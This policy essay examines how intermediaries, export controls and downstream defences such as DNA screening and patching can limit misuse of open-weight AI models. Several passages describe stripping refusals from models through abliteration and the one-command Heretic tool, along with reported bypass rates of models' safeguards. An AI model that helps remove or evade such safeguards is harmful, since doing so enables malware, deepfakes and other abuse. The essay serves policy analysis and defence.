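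Users cannot remove a control outside the model by changing the weights, as they can a trained refusal. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that a platform's own controls can survive fine-tuning that strips a model's internal protections. A cloud provider's identity check, for example, works the same on an altered model. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for fifteen. But this readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a well-resourced state running its own systems, and the ratings do not cover models on people's home computers.

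### Why a model's size matters

The memory that a model's weights need, in gigabytes, is roughly

N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights in billions and b is the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 7 billion weights needs 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits in an ordinary laptop. The free program llama.cpp, which appeared in March 2023, made this practical. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, explain that it uses compressed weights and can run on a computer's main processor and memory, whereas Meta's original software for its LLaMA models assumed an expensive Nvidia graphics card. Compression costs some precision and sometimes some quality.

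At four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. That would take 19 H100 processors, which would cost $475,000 at the $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues assumed. A model with 24 billion weights needs only about 12 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. Lee and colleagues put the price of a powerful card at about $1,600 when llama.cpp began and $3,400 now. A user needs more memory than the formula gives, because the program also stores its calculations on the text so far.

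Most people therefore use the largest models through a host. Lee and colleagues describe cloud APIs as the predominant way that people reach language models of all kinds. Nobody has a complete count for open-weight models, since people who run a model on their own computer need not report it to anyone. In July 2026, Lawfare put Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models. This figure shows heavy hosted use of open-weight models, but not what share of their total use is hosted.

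If the main hosts dropped a very large model, its users could still try to rent the hardware to run it. The cloud company would have a record of the rental, but twenty processors is too small an order to attract much attention. Ansari points out that checks designed for training runs, where a few identifiable customers commit to long jobs, are harder to apply to people running models, who send huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Inspecting those requests would also intrude far more on privacy.

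Hosts have no such control over small models. The main protection is that small models are less capable, and it weakens as developers fit more capability into the same memory.

Some hosts don't want to restrict use. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed and charges customers by the amount of text they send. A host like this could screen requests but has made the lack of screening part of its product.

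### Models with their refusals removed

The Venice model is one of a much larger group of uncensored models, most of them free. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face that their makers had deliberately altered to remove refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

Modifying and distributing a model usually involves several people. One person removes the refusals, often by abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusing and suppresses it. Someone else compresses the altered model so that it runs on a home computer. A registry such as Ollama may then list it, and anyone can download it with a single command, without the skill needed to remove the refusals.

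The person who removes a model's refusals now needs little skill too. Before November 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of how a model's layers operate. A free tool called Heretic then reduced the job to one command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new models with refusals removed each month before Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

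These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results without checking its accuracy against human judgements, and because several repositories may contain the same weights. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 stripped models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads. Download counts do not show how many people use the models, and many stripped models still refuse some requests. In a study that 10a Labs cites, stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

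It is harder to find out what people do with stripped models, whose refusals have been removed. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that use or recommend one on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, including nine that generate malware. The rest could have legitimate uses, such as testing a company's own security or writing adult fiction. Most of the 1,643 projects attracted little interest. Together, all of them had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, or an average of seven each. These numbers don't measure harm, but they show that removing refusals has become routine.

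### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face could probably reduce the supply considerably by acting against a few accounts. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, and the owner of one claims to be on another's team. It also found that 61% of the people who strip models had published only one. Closing those three accounts would affect far more copies than pursuing more than a thousand individual makers.

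The benefit might not last. The largest of the three, mradermacher, takes public requests and converts models semi-automatically, so a replacement could do the same work fairly easily. Another, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says that copies of those models persist elsewhere, which is plausible, but it collected its data before the removal, so the data can't show how much harder the models became to find.

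So far Hugging Face has mostly left these models up. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the stripped models were flagged for violating the site's content policy, and the flag was a warning on the model's page. Hugging Face has also been inconsistent about what it removes. 404 Media reported that the site took down models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

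A stricter policy would still have to deal with models derived from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face were of models at least two modifications away from the original. A site that removes a stripped model may therefore also have to look for merged, compressed and retrained versions of it under other names, including some with no record of where they came from.

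### The route through llama.cpp

Hugging Face also influences what happens after the download. Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 changes made between March 2023 and March 2026 to llama.cpp, the most widely used software for running models locally. Many of the tools people use to run models at home, including Ollama and LM Studio, rely on it. Its founding team, who maintain the software, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face has also contributed code that converts models from its site and loads them directly.

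Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is approaching an "obligatory passage point", a sociologist's term for something everyone must go through to get what they want. They worry about concentrated power, but someone worried about misuse could see an opportunity in the same findings. The companies that make models rarely adapt them to run in llama.cpp. They supplied only 6.7% of the model-specific changes, and the core team and unaffiliated contributors made most of the rest. If the maintainers declined to support a dangerous model with a new design, fewer people could run it at home.

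This power has clear limits. The code's licence lets anyone copy and change it, so other programmers could add the missing support. A downloaded file runs without contacting Hugging Face. A stripped model usually has the same design as its original, so it needs no new support. Most local users go through Hugging Face because it is convenient, and someone with a strong reason to avoid it can do so.

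Convenience may still affect the amount of misuse. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub projects mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. New projects became much more common from mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before Heretic increased the supply of stripped models. The timing suggests that a registry could deter some casual users by delisting stripped models, even if the files remained available elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth.

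### Sexual images of real people

The best-documented attempt to control open weights through intermediaries concerns sexual images made without the subject's consent. Someone can make them by fine-tuning an open image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, on photographs of a particular person. The LoRA method of fine-tuning produces a small additional file that makes the model generate images of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this takes as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

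Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the about 2,000 models of real people that the researchers examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

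These figures are counts of models, not of sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and instead judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 5,000 of the Civitai models had the tag "sexy" and only 77 had "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people on its pages, which gave creators a reason to be discreet. It did not clearly prohibit models that could produce such depictions, so a creator could stay within the rules by advertising a model with non-sexual pictures.

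Civitai enforced its rules about children more strictly. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making realistic images of minors. A repository can evidently keep some kinds of model off its pages, but people can still make abusive images of children with general-purpose models on their own computers.

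Civitai also generated images on its own site, which made it dependent on suppliers. 404 Media reported that OctoML ran this service on Amazon's servers and that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML added safeguards and then stopped working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai was still selling image generation in 2025, so losing this supplier did not end the service.

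Card processors achieved more. Under pressure from them, Civitai first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on images of real people, and made those images harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on May 23, 2025, after which users could not buy the site's currency or start new memberships. That same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

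The pressure spread to a similar site, Tensor.Art, which announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Because a payment processor can threaten a site's whole income, it can bring about such restrictions without examining any model, but it has little leverage over people who give the files away.

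Many of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them, although the site's content policy already prohibited material published without the consent of the people it represents. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* brought to its attention.

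About a seventh as many models reappeared as Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, and Civitai's total had probably grown by the time of the ban. The ban may therefore have made most of these models harder to find, but nobody knows how many people kept private copies or moved to other sites.

### "Nudify" apps and the Take It Down Act

People can make such images without handling model files, by uploading an ordinary photograph to a "nudify" app that returns a fake nude. The European Union and the United Kingdom have both taken steps to ban these apps. In July 2026, Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* described a study in which the non-profit AI Forensics examined Spaces, a Hugging Face service for running and sharing AI tools, and found weak safeguards against intimate images. Hugging Face supplies the cloud service, so it could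 filter requests or shut down the tools, and the openness of the weights does not excuse it from doing so.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, deals with the images themselves. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. These sites and apps had until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

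The Act applies regardless of which model somebody used, so it still works when the developer, repository and cloud provider have no control left. However, it applies only after someone has published an image or threatened to. To get an image removed, the victim must find it and make a request, and the removal process can't delete copies on other people's devices. The Act also doesn't prohibit sharing a model that could make the images.

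It is unclear whether these measures have reduced the number of images. Hawkins and colleagues explain that platforms cannot supply statistics on what people generate with downloaded models. Intermediaries changed what the largest sites offered, but part of the supply moved elsewhere. Anyone with photographs and a suitable graphics card can also make a new model of the same person. But many people who would use a nudify app on impulse might not go to that trouble, so the restrictions probably prevented some abuse.

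### Where export controls can work

Governments can require intermediaries to act, for example through export controls. Khawam thinks these controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Published weights are themselves hard to control. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted. American export law has long excluded much information that is already public, and a licence requirement would have little effect on files that anyone abroad can download. Commerce later said it would not enforce the rule.

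The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied export controls to hosted models. The law is unsettled on whether a company has "exported" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, a question raised in a Harvard Law Review blog essay. The order worked in practice because every request went through Anthropic's computers, whereas a downloaded model can run abroad without involving any American company.

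Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on physical goods have a better record than controls on software and data. That favours controls on the chips that the largest models need. But a chip seller has influence only at the moment of sale. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* compares selling chips with renting them out through the cloud. When a chip is sold, a government can control which country it first goes to, but has no direct control over resale and cannot see what the owner runs. A cloud provider can restrict access by country, check customers' identities repeatedly and see how much computing they use.

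For open-weight models, Khawam's condition seems easiest to meet when a foreign customer wants to rent many advanced processors from a company that must obey the controlling government. It is much harder to meet for a model that runs on a laptop. Because processor licences apply regardless of the model being run, chip controls also affect hospitals and universities that want to run large models for harmless reasons.

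### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Many of the American proposals in 2026 concerned where a model came from more than what it could do. According to Tech Policy Press, administration officials suggested they would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a competitor's. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected in July that the administration would put several Chinese technology firms on the Entity List to protect investment in American models. American firms need a licence to supply a company on that list, so a listing could make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy chips. It would not obviously stop Americans from using weights the developer had already published.

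Regulating hosts would affect use more directly. In September, Lawfare described reported plans for an order that would make American firms liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could remove the most convenient way for people in the United States to use the largest of these models. Since Chinese models account for much of the usage on OpenRouter, many businesses would have to change models or find a foreign host.

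American control could weaken if customers move to a foreign host. An American cloud company can keep logs, respond to a court order and ban an abusive customer. If its customers move to a host in China, American investigators lose that access and the customers' data goes abroad. Investigators would have no view of customers who switch to running smaller models on their own machines. The rule would make more sense as protection against a hidden flaw in a Chinese model or as economic retaliation than as a way to prevent misuse, because someone planning a crime is unlikely to care which country hosts the model.

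Deciding what counts as a Chinese model would also be difficult. Two days after the June directive, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, as Lawfare reported. If a rule exempted such derivatives, people could easily avoid it by slightly modifying a Chinese model and publishing it under a new name. Including derivatives would affect a very large number of models, some of whose users may not know their origin.

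Industry opposition has been strong. Tech Policy Press describes a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, to defend open models. It says the campaign helped keep open-weight models out of the government's AI risk review, and argues that this went too far.

China could restrict its own models more effectively, because its government can act before a developer publishes them. Uren reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Xi Jinping called for both in a speech in July. A Chinese restriction would prevent the release of future Chinese models but would not affect weights already in circulation.

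### Mirrors, foreign hosts and offline use

Supporters of the premise can reply that people can get around all these controls. If Hugging Face removes a model, users can post a copy on another site. One country's hosting ban does not bind hosts elsewhere, and repositories such as China's ModelScope are outside American control. Developers can also use the restrictions to market their models. Lawfare notes that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive and advertised that any enterprise could download it and run it on its own hardware. Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would probably be "porous and ineffective" and could disrupt innovation.

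Offline use is the hardest to control. A person who already has a small model, the software to run it and a computer needs nothing from a repository, cloud provider or card processor. Even if every country adopted the same law, authorities could enforce it against that person only through evidence of what they did, or by searching their computer.

Intermediaries cannot recover all the control the developer gave up by releasing the weights, but they can be useful without stopping everyone. Making a tool harder to get or use deters people with a weak motive and may make an abusive business unprofitable. Where harm comes from many casual users, as with fake nudes, this inconvenience could prevent a good deal of it. How much it prevents depends on whether the remaining sites are easy to find and whether their operators are willing to cooperate.

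Controls that stop 99 out of 100 would-be attackers could still fail to prevent a rare and very destructive attack, because a single determined group may be enough to carry it out. A group that needs one of the largest models has to buy or rent expensive hardware, and somebody may notice. But if a small model is good enough, the group can work unobserved on machines it already owns, and the next outsider able to stop it may be a DNA supplier or the defenders of the network it attacks.

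## Defences where the harm would occur

Even when a model runs offline, its output does no harm until somebody acts on it, for example by sending a phishing email, growing a virus or breaking into a network. Defences against these acts work the same way whichever model was used. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that protection against misuse should concentrate on the places where such acts are attempted, which they call "attack surfaces". If defences there are strong enough, the model is not the only point of control, even for a copy that nobody can monitor. The argument applies poorly to some harms, such as fake nudes, where the only further step is somebody sharing the image.

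### Why one blocked step can be enough

Most serious attacks take several steps, and failing at any of them ends the attack. If an attacker gets past step i with probability pᵢ, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all n steps is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A defender guards the last step, cutting the chance there to 5%. A capable AI model raises the chance to 90% at any step it helps with.

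| Situation | Chance at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard, no AI | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Guard on the last step, no AI | 50%, 50%, 50%, 5% | 0.625% |
| No guard, AI helps with one step | 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 11.25% |
| No guard, AI helps with all four | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 65.6% |
| Guard holds, AI helps with the other three | 90%, 90%, 90%, 5% | 3.6% |
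| AI helps with three steps and weakens the guard | 90%, 90%, 90%, 50% | 36% |

Guarding one step of an attack well cuts an AI-assisted attacker's chance of success from 65.6% to 3.6%. That attacker is still almost six times as likely to succeed as one who faces the same guard without AI. If the model also helps the attacker get past the guard, most of the protection disappears. Defenders should therefore look for a step where a model is little use, such as obtaining a physical object.

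The formula can be badly wrong when the steps are not independent. Suppose that half of 100 groups are competent enough to pass every step and the other half are so incompetent that they fail every step. The pass rate at each step is 50%, as in the first row of the table, but half the groups complete the attack instead of one in sixteen. A guard that stops only the incompetent half would look effective but prevent no attacks, because those groups would have failed anyway.

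The formula also holds only if every route includes the guarded step, since an attacker who can go round it will. It gives the chance of success for a single attempt. At 0.625% per attempt, someone who attacks 1,000 similar companies independently is almost certain to get into at least one. A hacker can automate that many attempts, whereas each failure in a laboratory takes weeks of work and more materials, so the same odds protect much better against a homemade pathogen than against a break-in.

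### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Besides information, a would-be bioterrorist needs an organism or the genetic material to build one, equipment, practical skill and a way to spread the result. A language model can give advice on much of this but cannot supply any of the materials.

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA online from specialist companies. Before shipping an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, call synthetic DNA and similar molecules an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology.

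Until recently, screening orders for synthetic DNA was voluntary in the United States. On November 5, 2026, the government issued a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it will not fully apply until October 2027.

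Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found several gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal money and requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs. He worries about buyers who spread short orders across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the rules apply only in the US and only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but don't have to. Gronvall also noted that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so some routes to a dangerous organism may avoid screening. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to implement the policy quickly, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that it will have the money.

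Congress could extend DNA synthesis screening beyond federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that a draft of such a law already exists. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) says that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but not for a small company that sells only in its own country.

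Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Present coverage is presumably lower. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those could spot a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of picking one that would catch the order. But a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could simply order from one of them. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

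As of December 2026, this chokepoint is narrow but only partly protected. American biologists with federal grants will soon have to use suppliers that check, but privately funded buyers and buyers in other countries may be able to find suppliers that don't. The checks therefore offer little protection against an attacker who tries several suppliers.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

Practical skill has been the other main barrier, and AI may be lowering that barrier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment went wrong. By contrast, OpenAI's altered gpt-oss had done worse than a strong expert at finding mistakes in protocols.

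Troubleshooting is worrying because it helps at every stage of laboratory work. A novice who would otherwise give up after a failed experiment can describe the result and get a list of likely causes. That could raise several of the probabilities in the formula at once.

A model that beats experts at answering questions may still not make a novice competent. Novices may not notice that something has gone wrong, may describe it badly, or may lack the manual skill to follow correct advice. The study in which 527 non-specialists wrote attack plans did not test whether they could carry them out. To find out how much AI lowers the skill barrier, researchers would have to watch novices attempt harmless versions of the work, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Until the size of the effect is clear, it would be unwise to rely on lack of skill as a defence. DNA screening is less affected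 by this uncertainty, because a supplier can refuse an order regardless of the customer's skill.

Screening is only one layer of defence. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats, so the defences beyond screening have gaps too.

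### The measured lag in cyber skills

In software, the main downstream defence is to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use them. Defenders with access to the best closed models have some time to do this before open-weight models catch up.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that closed models led open-weight models by four to seven months. Its researchers gave both the same tests, looked for the closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

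The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

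The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

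Other measurements give similar results. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber skills. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses the newer GLM-5.3 using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

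A lag in months is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the better model is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

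If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing the attack one time in ten would require a 93% chance of success at each step. Completing it six or seven times in ten would require between 98% and 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in a model's reliability can greatly weaken the protection a long sequence gives defenders. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, likewise attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of security than to reliability over long operations. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

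These tests probably overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company. The Last Ones has a planted route in, no staff watching the network, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. However, on December 1 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed models had broken into a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, in every run they completed. If the lag holds, open-weight models could do the same by about the middle of 2027. But AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in spring 2026.

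### How long patching takes

In 2026, Anthropic used its lead to help selected defenders by giving them early access, through Project Glasswing, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities and write working attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper judges that open-weight models with similar abilities had arrived five months after the announcement. Barry's figure is less alarming, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

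After a vulnerability is found, software makers still have to repair it, and every affected user has to install the repair. Repairing 10,000 vulnerabilities in five months would mean completing about 67 a day. Maintainers of many projects would share that work, but some of them are volunteers.

A published fix can also help attackers, because anyone who reads the changed code can work out what was wrong with the old version. The patch gap is the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in the Firefox browser. They gave the model up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when each version came out.

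GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without further action by the visitor. The fastest attack took 12 hours to develop. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments. No provider's safeguards stopped the work. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost around another $100,000 and failed.

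Both browsers now ship updates every week, so an attacker who needs two days still has several days to use the result. The lag of four to seven months does not help here, because the attacker already has a good enough model and can get the missing information from the fix. The lag does help with old flaws that nobody has found yet, and there are plenty of them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.AI says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

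Browsers are among the easier products to patch because they update themselves. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, a commentator named Gallagher expects cheap open-weight models to do the most damage to industrial systems, security cameras and building controls. Owners of these systems often don't know what devices they have and rarely update them. The preparation time makes no difference for a device that nobody maintains. Gallagher gives no figures.

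The Firefox experiment also gives some support to the argument from sequential steps. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, adds that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

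Saxe argues against this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, saying that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single task. Criminals already buy stolen logins and tools from one another, and AI agents running on private machines could help them break in, stay in and spread through a network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that early in an attack, the attacker has to find a weakness and then write code that uses it, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview is much better at both. This is the case in the table where AI helps with every step.

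Cyberattacks in general therefore have no chokepoint. A single product can have a narrow, guarded one, as when Mozilla patches Firefox for almost all its users, but an attacker can usually choose another product or victim.

### Email filters and social media platforms

Phishing is a better case for downstream defence. The recipient's email provider can compare the link with a list of known dangerous sites and scan the attachment, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these tools have been around for a couple of decades and have gradually become pretty good. They give no detection rates, so this is an informed judgement.

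AI-written text does not directly weaken a filter that checks links and files. It could weaken one that looks for the same wording in thousands of messages, because a model can write each message differently. An attacker who targets one person with a new website may also get past a list of known malicious sites. Bulk phishing by email has a fairly narrow and guarded chokepoint, since every message has to pass through the recipient's email provider, but fraud by telephone or private message does not pass through it.

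Disinformation is harder to stop because a misleading post may contain nothing false and no malicious link. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend detecting and labelling automated accounts, so that platforms don't have to judge every claim. A campaign that wants a large audience needs the main platforms, so there are again few places to defend, but the strength of the defence depends on each company's willingness to act. A propagandist who uses real people's accounts would be hard to catch this way.

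Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences like these burden everyone else. For instance, people have to become more suspicious of all photographs and videos, including genuine ones, because any of them could now be fake.

### Whether open weights favour defenders

Supporters of open weights say that defenders need these models at least as much as attackers do. The July 2026 open letter, signed by 77 organisations, made this case, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

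Running a model locally has considerable practical advantages for defenders. A hospital or bank can search its own code for flaws without sending that code to another company. A local model also avoids a host's filters, which can mistake legitimate security work for an attack and block it. It may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders can also fine-tune a model for a particular job. Thinking Machines cites the team that fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities and won a competition with it run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. OpenAI similarly turned its gpt-oss models into classifiers that check text against a written policy.

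Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2024 essay that the security profession had generally come to prefer everyone having offensive tools to only attackers having them. That preference made sense when restricting a tool mostly inconvenienced honest people. Project Glasswing offered a different choice, in which some defenders had a powerful tool for several months and most attackers did not. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but the Firefox experiment suggests that finding is out of date.

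In a July 2026 post on the company's site, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the open letter and opposed a ban on open weights, but thought wide access at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

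How much screening would help depends on what "widely available" covers. If an attacker has to buy synthetic DNA from a company that can refuse the order, better screening could offset some of the advantage a model provides. If ordinary supplies are enough, screening would do little, and defenders would have to rely on vaccines, hospitals and early detection. Open weights might speed up vaccine design, but they would help much less with clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery.

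A defender who finds a software flaw can protect millions of people with a single repair, if those people install it. Open weights therefore probably favour defenders most where updates are quick and automatic, and favour attackers where devices go unpatched for years. A small company with no security staff may lack the time to benefit from a model that criminals can use against it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

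The parties to this dispute have commercial interests in it. Anthropic's business depends on closed models, and Z.AI promotes itself through open ones. Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and basing the release decision on the results.

Events since the release of GLM-5.3 have not settled the matter. In early October 2026, more than a month after the weights were released, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been open. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October", and the firms that respond to cyberattacks came under strain. Lambert largely stands by the earlier view and still thinks open models help to balance attack and defence, but admits being nervous about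 it.

A rise in disclosures is ambiguous because it can result from either defenders or attackers searching harder. It would be more useful to know how many flaws attackers exploited before owners of the affected machines installed a fix, and whether that number is rising faster for products that update slowly.

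## Whom withholding or staging a release delays

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something equally good. A foreign intelligence service that has already stolen the model gains nothing when the developer publishes the weights, but a hospital that had no access may gain a great deal. Whether open weights favour attackers or defenders therefore depends partly on what each side could have had without them.

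### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
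3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
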